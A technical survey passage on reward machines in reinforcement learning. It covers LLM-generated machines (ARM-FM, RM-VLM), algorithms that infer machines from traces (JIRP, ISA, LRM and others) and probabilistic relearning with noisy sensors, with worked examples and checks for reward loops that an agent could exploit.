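In one experiment, agents on a grid of letters read a number N from 1 to 10 at A, then had to visit B, C, and finally D exactly N times. Agents whose machines stored N learned the task for every N tested. Agents with counting reward automata failed for N above 3 because the designers had defined events only for numbers up to 3. Within that range, agents that combined counting automata with counterfactual replay learned faster than those that stored N. An agent that received the verdicts but not the remaining specification failed to learn reliably even with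 N fixed at 1. Storing numbers can give the machine infinitely many states, and tabular Q-learning then has no convergence guarantee.

Brindise and colleagues avoid progression because it discards information about how the agent got to its current position. Their method keeps the whole formula and marks each part of it as true, false or open at every time step. Suppose the agent must collect keys A and B, and has only A. Progression keeps only "F key B", while their method also records that "F key A" is true and that "F key B" and the whole formula are open. Such records could help a designer find agents that complete the same task in different ways. The method can mark a formula as open even when logic alone settles it, as with φ ∧ ¬φ, which is always false. Brindise and colleagues offer a theory and a prototype, and leave extensive experiments to later work.

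In both methods, only the agent's place in the task changes during a run. The specification stays as the designer wrote it.

### ARM-FM: from a sentence to a machine

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, start from plain English. A foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes the machine in four steps:

1. One copy of the model, the generator, receives the task and a description of the environment and writes a machine as plain text. The prompt asks for as few states as possible, rewards along the way, and events that test conditions ("has key") instead of naming actions ("pick up").
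2. A second copy, the critic, looks for missing events, unpenalized setbacks and rewards that an agent could exploit. The generator then revises the machine, and the two repeat the process. A person can replace the critic in any round.
3. Another generator and critic write the event detectors, with one short Python function per event. The function for "has key" looks up what the agent is carrying in the simulator. Together these functions form the labelling function.
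4. The model describes each machine state in a phrase such as "pick up a blue key". An embedding model turns the phrase into a list of numbers, and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.

During training, the policy takes these numbers as input instead of the index of the machine state. Learning to pick up a blue key can then help the agent pick up a red one, even if the two phrases belong to different machines. The agent receives the environment's reward plus the machine's. All editing happens before training, and the machine then stays fixed.

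In DoorKey, a grid task, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. The generator and critic needed three rounds to write this machine:

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | has key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | no longer has key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₁ | door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₂ | at goal | u₃ | 1.0 |

Creus Castanver and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate such machines and tested them in several simulators. On DoorKey grids of various sizes, a DQN agent with the machine beat a plain DQN agent, one with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly. On three harder grid tasks, the agent with the machine earned close to the maximum reward, while the others made no progress. In Craftium, a 3D world modelled on Minecraft, an agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. It learned the whole sequence with the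 machine but made minimal progress without it. In Meta-World, a simulator for robot arms, the machine raised success rates on most of the five tasks.

Each result averages only three runs. The competing agents also lacked the machine's intermediate rewards, and none of them used a hand-written machine. The experiments therefore show that generated machines are useful, but not how they compare with machines written by experts.

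The researchers trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a generator of grid puzzles. With both the machine's rewards and the state descriptions, the agent kept a high success rate on ten tasks. With the descriptions alone, its performance fell quickly as they added tasks. With the rewards alone, it learned something but could not tell which subgoal was active. In another test, they trained an agent on two tasks and then gave it the machine for a third, which combined familiar subgoals. The agent solved it without further training. This single demonstration in one domain suggests that a designer could give an agent a new task by replacing its machine, as long as the new states describe things the agent has already learned to do.

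When open language models of various sizes wrote reward machines for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, the larger models were correct more often. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the machines, and its scores may favour the Qwen3 family, which includes Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest generators.

### What people had to correct

Creus Castanver and colleagues list the human help that each set of machines needed. People intervened in three of seven cases:

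| Environment | Fault in the generated machine | Human correction |
|---|---|---|
| UnlockPickup | No transition for an agent that drops the key | Asked for a transition that reflects the lost progress |
| KeyCorridor | Too few intermediate rewards | Suggested rewards for crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Meta-World | Rewards led the robot to grasp the object and not move it | Rescaled the rewards but kept the events |

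In the other four cases, including Craftium and the 1,000 puzzles, nobody changed anything. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the number of corrections is a poorer guide to newer models than the kinds of fault. The generator described the successful path well, but it was less reliable at describing what happens when an agent stops halfway or goes back.

Some faults remained after the review. The published KeyCorridor machine still has no transition for dropping the key, so if the agent drops it, the machine stays in the state for holding the key. The published Craftium machine uses a state, u₄, that is not in its list of states. It also attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that do not exist, so the machine as printed would reward only wood. Since the agent learned the full sequence, the code that ran presumably differed from the printed version. A simple program could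 catch both Craftium errors by checking that every state is on the list and every reward belongs to an existing transition. Catching the KeyCorridor error requires knowing that the agent can drop the key in that environment.

### A machine that pays the agent to loop

A missing penalty can do more damage than a missing transition. Take the DoorKey machine and delete the −0.2 for losing the key. The agent can now pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again, earning 0.2 on every second step. With γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth

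0.2 · (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 10.05

Suppose an agent that does the task properly picks up the key on its first step, opens the door on its tenth and reaches the goal on its twentieth. There it earns 1 from the machine and 1 from the environment. Its return is

0.2 + 0.3 · 0.99⁹ + 2 · 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 2.13

Looping is worth almost five times as much. Even if episodes end after 100 steps, looping is worth about 6.4. More training does not help, because the optimal policy for this machine never opens the door. With the penalty restored, each round earns 0.2 − 0.99 · 0.2 = 0.002, and looping forever is worth only about 0.10.

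A designer can check a machine for this fault by adding up the rewards around every cycle, meaning every path that returns to the state where it began. If the sum is positive, the agent can gain reward by repeating the cycle. Creus Castanver and colleagues formalize this check and conclude that an optimal policy for the machine is also optimal for the original task if no cycle has a positive sum and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing.

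They state that all their machines meet the condition, but the published Meta-World machine does not. It contains this cycle:

| Step | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ to u₁ | hand near object | 0.20 |
| u₁ to u₂ | object grasped | 0.40 |
| u₂ to u₀ | grasp lost | −0.40 |
| Sum | | 0.20 |

The machine also has a direct edge from u₀ to u₂ with a reward of 0.40. The penalty cancels that reward, but not the 0.60 that the agent gets by going through u₁. This is one of the machines whose rewards a person had already rescaled. The reward for success is 1.50, and the robots with the machine still did better on most tasks, so the loop may have done little harm. Raising both the penalty and the direct edge's reward to 0.60 would remove the net gain from the loop.

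A person can check a five-state machine by hand for cycles whose rewards have a positive sum. For a larger machine, a program can treat it as a graph, reverse the sign of every reward and run the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which detects cycles with a negative sum. The check should include edges that return to the same state, such as the one that rewarded the coffee agent for standing still. It should also cover rewards given for every change in a specification, since a specification may return to an earlier form. A person still has to review the results because some positive cycles are intentional, such as one that rewards a patrol robot for each lap.

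Passing the check stops the agent from looping, but it does not guarantee the original optimal policy when γ is below 1. For example, a DoorKey agent might have a choice of two keys, one 2 steps away on a 22-step route and the other 15 steps away on a 21-step route. On both routes, the agent opens the door four steps before the goal. The shorter route is better in the original task, but with the machine's rewards the longer route is worth 2.070 and the shorter one 2.065, because the agent reaches the nearby key sooner and the reward for it is discounted less. The shaping formula γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) from the previous section avoids this distortion.

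### RM-VLM: detecting events in images

ARM-FM's event detectors read the simulator's internal state, which a robot with only a camera does not have. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model as the labelling function. A language model first derives a shared set of propositions from all the task descriptions, then writes a machine for each task. The vision-language model answers questions about images from recorded episodes, such as whether the drawer is open. Google's Gemma-4-31B served as both models.

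Because the model's answers can be wrong, the agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each machine state. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, every object has both a colour and a shape, and the model outputs "red" but no shape. If the agent treated the label as certain, the machine would move to the accepting state. With a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the belief instead gives the initial state a probability of 0.94, since "red" alone is probably a mistake. If the model outputs "red" and "circle", the accepting state gets 0.84. The agent's reward is the change in its expected total reward so far under this belief.

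Parac and Ardon tested the written machines separately. Over ten runs on each of 12 tasks, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to an expert's, and the other six were malformed. The prompt made a large difference. The language model did best when asked to write a small machine for each independent subtask, which a program then combined. When asked to write a single machine, it failed in all 30 runs on three robot tasks whose steps can be done in several orders.

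The agents themselves trained with the expert-written machines. Their success rates therefore measure how well the image labels and the belief work, and not the whole path from sentence to policy. These are the average rates over five runs for some of the tasks:

| Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | Same agent with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit six objects in a set colour order | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
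| Robot arm: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot arm: put cube in drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3D room: collect three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The agents without a machine had to work from the full task description or from example behaviour, so much of the gap comes from having a correct machine. Using image labels reduced performance only slightly on most tasks. The exception was the closing and locking task, where the vision-language model correctly classified whether the window was fully open in only 59 percent of frames. Another learning algorithm reached 0.92 on that task with the same image labels, so the labels were not the only weakness.

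The method still needs some labelled recordings to estimate how often the detector errs on each proposition. As in ARM-FM, the machine is finished before training starts, and only the belief about the current machine state changes during an episode.

### Symbolic machines without a labelling function

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* replaces the labelling function with guards. Each transition in a symbolic reward machine has a guard, a formula that tests the observation directly. For example, the guard for entering an office could be 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6. For any observation, the guards must determine exactly one next state.

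If a user supplies the machine, the agent learns with QSRM, which performs the same updates as QRM but evaluates guards instead of labels. The two methods gave identical results when they started from the same random seeds. Both found optimal policies on two tasks in a discrete OfficeWorld. With neural networks, QSRM did well but not optimally in a continuous OfficeWorld and on a driving task in which a car had to climb one hill, return to the valley and slow almost to a stop, then climb the opposite hill. A DQN agent that received the last 100 observations but no machine did worse on all of these tasks.

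However, a guard contains the office's coordinates, so someone has to edit the machine if the office moves. With a labelling function, only the detector would need an update.

QSRM never edits its machine, but a second algorithm, LSRM, relearns its machine during training. Like the method of Xu and colleagues, LSRM uses stored counterexamples, but it also has to choose the guards, and it restarts policy learning with each new machine. The user supplies either the possible guards or only a template, such as a box with unknown limits. LSRM reached optimal performance in the discrete OfficeWorld and good performance in the continuous environments, where some of the limits it inferred were slightly off, such as 4.99995 instead of 5. Because it keeps every counterexample, it cannot adapt to a reward rule that changes.

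## Inferring a machine from experience

An agent that has neither a machine nor a description of its task can still infer a machine from its own episodes. It observes labels and rewards and has to find states and transitions that explain them. The standard method is joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), by Xu and colleagues, which was outlined in the first section. Most other methods differ from it in the traces they need, how they search for a machine, or what counts as a good machine.

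### The JIRP loop

JIRP alternates between acting and inference:

1. The agent runs an episode with its candidate machine and updates its Q-values as in QRM. For the machine state it is actually in, it uses the reward from the environment instead of the candidate's.
2. After the episode, it compares the rewards it received with those the candidate outputs for the same labels. If they all match, it goes on to the next episode.
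3. If any reward differs, it stores the trace as a counterexample.
4. The agent then searches for a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces the rewards of every stored trace. This becomes the new candidate. In the basic version the agent resets all Q-values, while a refinement copies some of them.

The search in step 4 is the hard part. With nine labels and four machine states, there are 4³⁶ possible transition functions, or about 5 · 10²¹. Deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues therefore propose using a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A variable in the formula might stand for "coffee moves the machine from u₀ to u₁". For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some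 machine with k states fits all stored traces. The first formula with a solution gives a smallest machine that fits the traces.

### Two traces that force a second state

Take the coffee task again, with one label per move and the agent starting at (4, 6). Suppose the first candidate has a single state and always outputs 0.

| Episode | Labels | Rewards received | Rewards predicted | New candidate |
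|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty, office | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | none |
| 2 | coffee, empty, empty, office | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | one state, pays 1 for every office label |
| 3 | empty, office | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | two states |

The agent does not store the first trace, because the candidate predicted it correctly. After episode 2 it therefore has only one stored trace, which a single-state machine that outputs 1 for any visit to the office can explain. Episode 3 contradicts that machine, and the formula for k = 1 now has no solution, since one state would have to output both 0 and 1 for the office label.

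With k = 2, the two stored traces leave two possibilities, apart from transitions that neither trace uses:

- Coffee moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, empty labels change nothing, and the office pays only in u₁.
- Every empty label switches the machine between u₀ and u₁, coffee changes nothing, and the office pays only in u₀.

The second machine ignores coffee and gives a reward of 1 after an even number of empty labels. The solver may return either machine, and the wrong one is hard to refute. Suppose the agent walks from (4, 6) to the office without hitting a wall and meets no event on the way except possibly coffee. The walk contains an odd number of empty labels if the agent skips the coffee and an even number if it visits the coffee machine once, so the wrong machine predicts the reward correctly in both cases. But if the agent skips the coffee and bumps into a wall once from an empty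 cell, it collects an even number of empty labels and receives 0 instead of the predicted 1. Once this third trace is stored, only the first machine fits all the traces.

### Why the smallest machine

Any consistent set of traces can be fitted by at least one machine. The agent could give every observed sequence of labels its own state, but that machine would only reproduce the rewards already seen and would not predict rewards for new sequences. A smaller machine has to use the same state for many sequences, so it also makes predictions about episodes the agent has not yet seen. These predictions can be wrong, as the example shows, but the agent can discover the error by acting.

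The preference for small machines also carries the convergence proof. Xu and colleagues argue as follows:

- The target machine fits every stored trace, so a smallest fitting machine never has more states than the target.
- The agent never deletes a trace, so each new candidate also fits the traces that refuted earlier ones. No candidate can return.
- Only finitely many distinct candidates of that size are possible, so at some point the agent stops replacing its machine.
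- If the last candidate were wrong on some label sequence that the environment can produce, it would also be wrong on a fairly short one. The agent sometimes acts at random, so it would eventually produce that sequence and find the counterexample.

"Fairly short" means at most 2^(|S|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the target machine. The proof requires episodes at least this long. For OfficeWorld's 108 cells and a two-state target, that is about 2 · 10³³ steps. This is a worst-case bound and doesn't indicate how long episodes need to be in practice. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their office experiments.

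Even then, the last candidate may differ from the true machine. In one typical run of JIRP on a driving task, where a car had to follow right-of-way rules, the final machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every possible drive.

### Merging states instead of solving formulas

SAT solving becomes too slow for large problems, so Xu and colleagues also adapted a classical algorithm called RPNI, which runs in polynomial time. It first builds a tree with one state for every sequence of labels that begins a stored trace. It then tries merging pairs of states and keeps each merge only if the machine still reproduces all the rewards.

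The two stored coffee traces give a tree with seven states, and the machine the algorithm infers from it depends on the order of the merges. If the algorithm first merges the initial state with the state after "empty", the machine stays in that state when it reads an empty label, and further merges lead to the correct two-state machine. If it first merges the initial state with the state after "coffee", it ends with the machine that counts empty labels. In general, the algorithm can also stop at a machine that is larger than necessary, so the convergence proof no longer applies.

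Xu and colleagues used this faster version in their experiments, with ten runs per task. They compared JIRP with Q-learning that recorded which labels had occurred so far, and with a hierarchical method:

| Domain | Steps until JIRP was optimal | Result of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100,000 | Near zero after up to 2 million steps |
| OfficeWorld, four tasks | 150,000 | 60 percent of the optimum after 200,000 steps |
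| Minecraft-like grid, four tasks | 400,000 | 50 percent of the optimum after 600,000 steps |

JIRP therefore worked well here even though its guarantee did not apply. The Q-learning agent is at a disadvantage in tasks where order matters, because it records which labels have occurred but not their order.

### Learning from outcomes with logic programs

JIRP needs the reward at every step. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) introduced ISA, which uses only the labels in each trace and whether the trace ended at the goal, ended at a dead end or was incomplete. ISA relies on inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that explains given examples. The background rules describe how any automaton processes a trace, and the search has to find the automaton's edges.

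Outcomes contain less information than rewards, so the coffee task needs one more trace. An automaton that accepts as soon as the agent has coffee fits both the successful walk and the direct walk to the office, so these two traces do not require an intermediate state. A third trace, from an episode still under way after the agent has picked up coffee, rules out this automaton. Together, the three traces require a state between the initial and the accepting one.

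ISA can generalize across labels, unlike JIRP's transition table. Each edge in ISA's automaton carries a condition such as "coffee and not office", which also covers labels the agent has never seen, such as coffee and mail together. The designer must supply the propositions and a limit on the number of edges from one state to another. Within that limit, ISA returns an automaton that is valid for all observed traces and has as few states as possible.

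The journal version, *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, speeds up the search by removing duplicate automata. Four intermediate states can be named in 24 ways, and without a naming rule the solver may examine the same automaton under each one. ISA numbers the states in the order a breadth-first search from u₀ reaches them, which leaves one naming per automaton. In grid worlds and a continuous domain, agents that learned their automata eventually earned average rewards comparable to those of agents with handcrafted ones.

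### Asking for the missing traces

JIRP and ISA learn from counterexamples as they turn up, while Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) gathers information through queries. The reward-machine version of L* first queries the rewards of particular label sequences and records them in a table. For example, if the rows are "nothing yet" and "coffee" and the column is "then office", the entries are 0 and 1, so the two rows must belong to different machine states. Once the table is complete enough to define a machine, the algorithm checks whether that machine is correct and uses any counterexample to add rows or columns.

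An agent has nobody to answer these questions, so it has to produce the label sequences by acting, which can be difficult or impossible. In the coffee example, no walk yields "coffee" and "office" on successive moves because the coffee machine and the office are not adjacent.

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) assumes that the agent knows the environment's transition probabilities and lacks only the reward function, so it can calculate how to reach a given sequence. The framework, called ARM (unrelated to ARM-FM), combines L* with planning and tests of the resulting machine. A later paper, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and Reynouard, 2020), proves that the agent's expected reward will eventually reach at least a reasonable value set by a domain expert. This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of an optimal policy, and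 its strength depends on the value the expert chooses.

### Finding the triggering events

All of these methods require a labelling function. Hyde and Santos (2024) do without one in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*. Their agent looks for reward conflicts, which are identical transitions (s, a, s′) with different rewards, such as a move from (4, 5) to (4, 4) that earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it. It then finds machine states that separate the conflicting cases.

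The search is an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. Here each variable is 0 or 1 and assigns one step of one trace to a pair of machine states, before and after the step. The constraints require that

- every trace starts in the initial machine state and continues from step to step without a jump;
- the same transition from the same machine state always leads to the same next machine state;
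- the same transition between the same two machine states always earns the same reward.

The agent first tries a machine with two states and adds another whenever the problem has no solution. Among the solutions, it picks one with the fewest hidden triggers, which are transitions that change the machine state.

In the coffee example, a single trigger resolves the conflict, but it could be either the step onto the coffee machine's cell or the step back off it. Both occur only in the successful walk, so the data do not show which one matters, and the agent has no concept of "coffee" that would favour one. The agent also has to identify triggers transition by transition, so it treats a new way of entering the cell as a new case.

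Hyde and Santos tested the method on four OfficeWorld tasks, with ten trials each:

| Task | Stored traces | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | about 4 | 0.1 s |
| Mail to office | about 8 | 0.6 s |
| Coffee and mail to office | about 39 | 4,200 s |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | about 44 | 12,000 s |

The agents learned optimal behaviour on all four tasks. On the third, however, their machines averaged about 3.2 states, fewer than the true machine has. Coffee and mail can come in either order, but some agents settled on one order and learned machines that left out the other. These machines were good enough for acting but did not describe the task correctly.

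Rewards along the way make inference much easier. In a second domain, the agent had to cook, eat and leave, with small penalties and rewards at each stage. Solving took 4.4 seconds in total. When the same total reward came only at the end, solving took about 1,100 seconds and required more than three times as many traces. The method assumes discrete states and actions and noise-free rewards.

### When predicting the reward is not enough

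So far the agent could see its position. If it sees less, a machine that predicts every reward may be useless as memory. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cookie task. Three rooms adjoin a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and eating it earns a reward of 1.

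One machine state is enough to predict the reward, because the label "ate a cookie" always gives a reward of 1 and every other label gives 0. But an agent in the hallway also needs to know whether it has pressed the button and which room it has already checked. A machine with four states records this: no cookie, a cookie in either the green or the blue room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

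Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as accurately as the whole history does. An optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original task. Such a machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states (probability distributions over the environment's true state).

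The LRM method approximates this by predicting labels. For each machine state u and current label σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that followed in the stored traces. LRM searches for a machine, up to a given number of states, that minimises the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all steps. If the machine has only one state, five labels can follow "hallway" once repeated labels are merged: the orange room, and the green and blue rooms each with or without a cookie. Each such step adds log 5, or about 1.61, to the sum. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the green room, only three labels can follow, and the step adds log 3, or about 1.10.

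The researchers compared four ways to solve this problem on 120 instances, with ten minutes for each. Exact solvers usually performed best when there were at most 10,000 steps of experience. On the larger instances, the best method was a simple local search, which starts from a random machine, changes one transition at a time and restarts when it gets stuck.

During training, the agent looks for a new machine when it meets a label outside N(u, σ). It adopts the new machine only if that machine scores better, and then learns its policy from scratch. In three such domains, these agents clearly outperformed four deep reinforcement learning methods, including ones with recurrent neural networks as memory. Counterfactual replay made learning faster. It also made learning less stable, because a step that is possible in one machine state may be impossible in another, such as finding a cookie in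 a room the agent knows to be empty. LRM skips replays that its stored traces don't support, which solves only part of the problem.

### A second machine for the dynamics

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) splits the memory into a reward machine and a transition machine. In its example, an agent earns its reward by visiting a toilet and then sitting on a sofa elsewhere, but the toilet is in a locked room that requires a key. The smallest reward machine has two states, before and after the toilet visit. It does not record whether the agent has the key, although this determines whether the door opens.

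Wu and colleagues add a transition machine, which has the same form as a reward machine but outputs the next observation instead of a reward. The agent's policy then depends on the observation and the states of both machines. Each machine can be as small as its own job allows, which avoids LRM's more complicated objective.

One algorithm infers both a transition machine and a reward machine by merging states, as in RPNI. It infers the transition machine first and adds that machine's state to the observations before inferring the reward machine. Otherwise, a locked door can look like a change in the reward, because the same move from the same place sometimes reaches the goal and sometimes does not.

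The researchers timed their method against the integer programming of Hyde and Santos and a method based on hidden Markov models:

| Grid | State merging | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, three task phases | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 × 4, four phases | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 × 5, five phases | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

On a random 25 × 25 grid, the algorithm found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, and a Q-learning agent that used them reached the optimal policy. Inferring the transition machine first kept the reward machine much smaller. Without the transition machine's state in the observations, the reward machine grew to 15 states with 10,000 traces and to 218 states with 1,000.

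Merging is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machines only if the traces cover every state and transition and contain evidence that distinguishes every pair of states, though less can suffice in practice. The method also requires a deterministic environment, so it doesn't suit robots that sometimes slip.

### Inferring the task from an expert's behaviour

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine without being given rewards, labels or propositions. The learner knows the environment's dynamics and can look up how likely an expert is to choose each action after any sequence of environment states. Their earlier paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), assumed that the labels were known.

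The method infers differences in machine state from differences in the expert's behaviour. Suppose the expert patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. In the same cell, it heads for B if it has just visited A, and for C if it has just visited B. Since the position is the same, the machine state must differ. Each such pair of histories adds the constraint that the two must end in different machine states. A SAT solver then looks for a transition function and a labelling function that satisfy all the constraints. A separate step recovers the rewards.

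Histories can be arbitrarily long, but Shehab and colleagues prove that those of up to |S| · u_max² steps suffice, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. If the true and inferred machines run side by side, there are at most |S| · u_max² combinations of environment state and the two machine states. A longer history must therefore visit some combination twice, and removing the loop between those visits doesn't change where the history ends. For 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256 steps.

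Even far shorter histories are too numerous to list, so the active version starts with short ones, collects machines that fit them, and then queries pairs of longer histories on which these machines disagree. The best query divides the machines evenly, so one answer can eliminate half of them.

In a 4 × 4 warehouse grid, a robot had to alternate between a pickup and a drop-off point and avoid a danger zone. Histories of three steps left more than 150,000 candidates. When the learner chose its questions by comparing 100 of them, all 15 trials reached the correct set by a length of 12. Random questions had made little progress by length 20. For the patrol task, the two versions compare as follows:

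| | All histories up to 9 steps | Selected histories up to 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that must differ | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for these pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Both versions end with 36 solutions because the learner has no names for states or events. It can reorder the three machine states in six ways and the three labels in six ways without changing the task. The more serious limitation is that the learner is given the expert's exact action probabilities, which it would normally have to estimate from a finite number of demonstrations.

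### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What the learner needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| JIRP with a SAT solver | Labels and rewards | Optimal policy in the limit, if episodes are long enough |
| JIRP with state merging | Labels and rewards | A machine that fits the stored traces, not always the smallest |
| ISA | Labels, outcomes and a limit on edges | Fewest states for the observed traces |
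| L* (ARM) | Labels, rewards and known dynamics | Eventually at least the value an expert sets |
| LRM | Labels, rewards and a limit on states | A perfect machine scores best with unlimited data, if one exists within the limit |
| Hidden triggers | States, actions and rewards | A machine that fits the stored traces |
| Reward and transition machines | Labels, observations, rewards, deterministic dynamics | The smallest correct machines, if the traces are complete enough |
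| Active inference | Known dynamics and an expert's policy | Histories up to a known length suffice |

Methods that need less prior knowledge usually require more computation or stronger assumptions about the environment, so there is little reason to do without reliable event detectors when they are available.

### One fixed target, exact labels, complete experience

JIRP's proof depends on three assumptions, and most of the other methods share them in some form. One is that the agent eventually sees every relevant trace. This fails if the agent stops exploring too early. Hyde and Santos switched off random actions after 90,000 episodes. An agent that by then always fetched coffee before mail would see almost no evidence about the other order.

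The labels must also be correct. Suppose the detector misses the coffee on the successful walk. The agent records empty, empty, empty, office and a reward of 1. If it later walks down, up, down, down without coffee, it records the same four labels and a reward of 0. No deterministic machine can output both rewards for the same labels. Parac and colleagues point out that most inference methods assume a perfect detector and that detection errors cause them to infer incorrect machines.

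Finally, there must be one fixed target machine. In JIRP's proof, this is what limits the size of the candidates, since the target fits every stored trace. If coffee deliveries stop earning a reward, as in the first section's example, the old and new traces contradict each other. What happens then depends on the method:

- JIRP's solver finds no solution for k = 2, 3, 4 or any other k, so the search continues until it hits a limit on size or time. The integer programme of Hyde and Santos adds machine states in the same way.
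- In the published pseudocode of Wu and colleagues, a later reward overwrites an earlier one when both belong to the same place in the tree. The result then depends on the order of the traces.
- LRM averages the rewards for each machine state and label. After equal numbers of old and new deliveries, its machine pays 0.5 for a delivery, which was never the rule. Its test for relearning checks only which labels follow one another, so a change in the reward alone does not trigger a new search.

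## Deciding when a surprising trace calls for a new machine

When labels and rewards are exact, a single counterexample proves that the candidate machine is wrong, so JIRP and ISA relearn as soon as they find one. When sensors or rewards are noisy, traces can seem to contradict even a correct machine, so the agent needs another test for when to relearn. The methods below supply one, and all of them assume that the task stays fixed.

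### Why one counterexample is not enough

Suppose an agent already has the correct reward machine for the coffee task, but its sensor misses the coffee on 1 percent of visits. In those deliveries, the agent records no coffee but still earns a reward of 1 at the office. Under the noise-free rule, it would discard the correct machine at the first such trace. The replacement would have to account for the reward without coffee, perhaps by counting empty labels, and would then mispredict ordinary episodes. Each further sensor error can add more states, so the machine overfits to the sensor's errors.

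Sometimes no deterministic reward machine can reproduce all the traces. This happens when two traces are prefix-inconsistent, meaning they begin with the same sequence of labels but have different rewards over those steps.

One faulty label can cause this. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, use a grid with two rows of five cells. The agent starts at the top left and has to bring coffee to the office without touching an obstacle. The coffee is in the second cell of the top row. In the bottom row, the second and third cells hold obstacles and the fourth is the office. Now suppose the sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row, and compare two walks:

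| Moves | Recorded labels | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, down | coffee, empty, obstacle, office | 1 |
| right, right, down, right | coffee, empty, obstacle, office | 0 |

The obstacle is false on the first walk and real on the second.

Some errors are harmless. Verginis and colleagues point out that if the task accepts either coffee or water, a sensor that mistakes water for coffee leaves the rewards predictable.

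### From a sensor reading to a belief

Prob-IRM, short for probabilistic induction of reward machines, extends ISA to sensors that make mistakes. Parac and colleagues published the current version in October 2026. The agent works out how probable each event is, given the sensor's output, instead of accepting a label as true.

Take a coffee sensor that fires on 99 percent of visits to a coffee machine and stays silent on 99 percent of visits to other cells. Two of OfficeWorld's 108 cells hold a coffee machine, so the agent starts from a probability of 2/108. When the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives

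P(coffee | detection) = (0.99 · 2/108) / (0.99 · 2/108 + 0.01 · 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The result is low because most cells have no coffee. Out of 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, 200 are to coffee cells and produce 198 correct detections. The other 10,600 produce 106 false alarms, about a third of all detections. When the sensor detects nothing, the probability of coffee is about 0.0002.

The agent combines these probabilities into a belief over machine states. Let b(u) be the current probability of machine state u, and P(L) the probability of label L at this step. The update is

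b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · P(L)

where the sum runs over all pairs of u and L for which the machine moves from u to u′. To get P(L), the agent multiplies the probabilities of the individual propositions, which it assumes to be independent given the sensor outputs.

In the coffee task, the agent begins at (4, 6) with b(u₀) = 0.9998. It steps left and the coffee sensor fires. The probability of u₀, where it still has no coffee, falls to 0.9998 · (1 − 0.6513), or about 0.35, and the probability of u₁, where it carries coffee, rises to about 0.65.

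A neural network chooses the action from this belief and the environment state. The agent trains the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also works in continuous environments. The machine's reward is the increase in belief in the accepting state minus the increase in belief in the rejecting state. For shaping, the agent averages the potentials Φ(u), weighted by its belief in each machine state u.

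### The relearning test

The labels are uncertain, but Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended: at the goal, at a dead end or at neither. This gives the agent something reliable to compare its belief with. After each episode, it computes the cross-entropy error

error = −ln(probability the final belief gives to the actual outcome)

If the agent reaches the goal when its belief assigns the accepting state a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11. If that probability is only 0.02, the error is 3.91. The agent averages the errors of all episodes since it last relearned and relearns when the average exceeds a threshold β. The experiments used β = 0.6.

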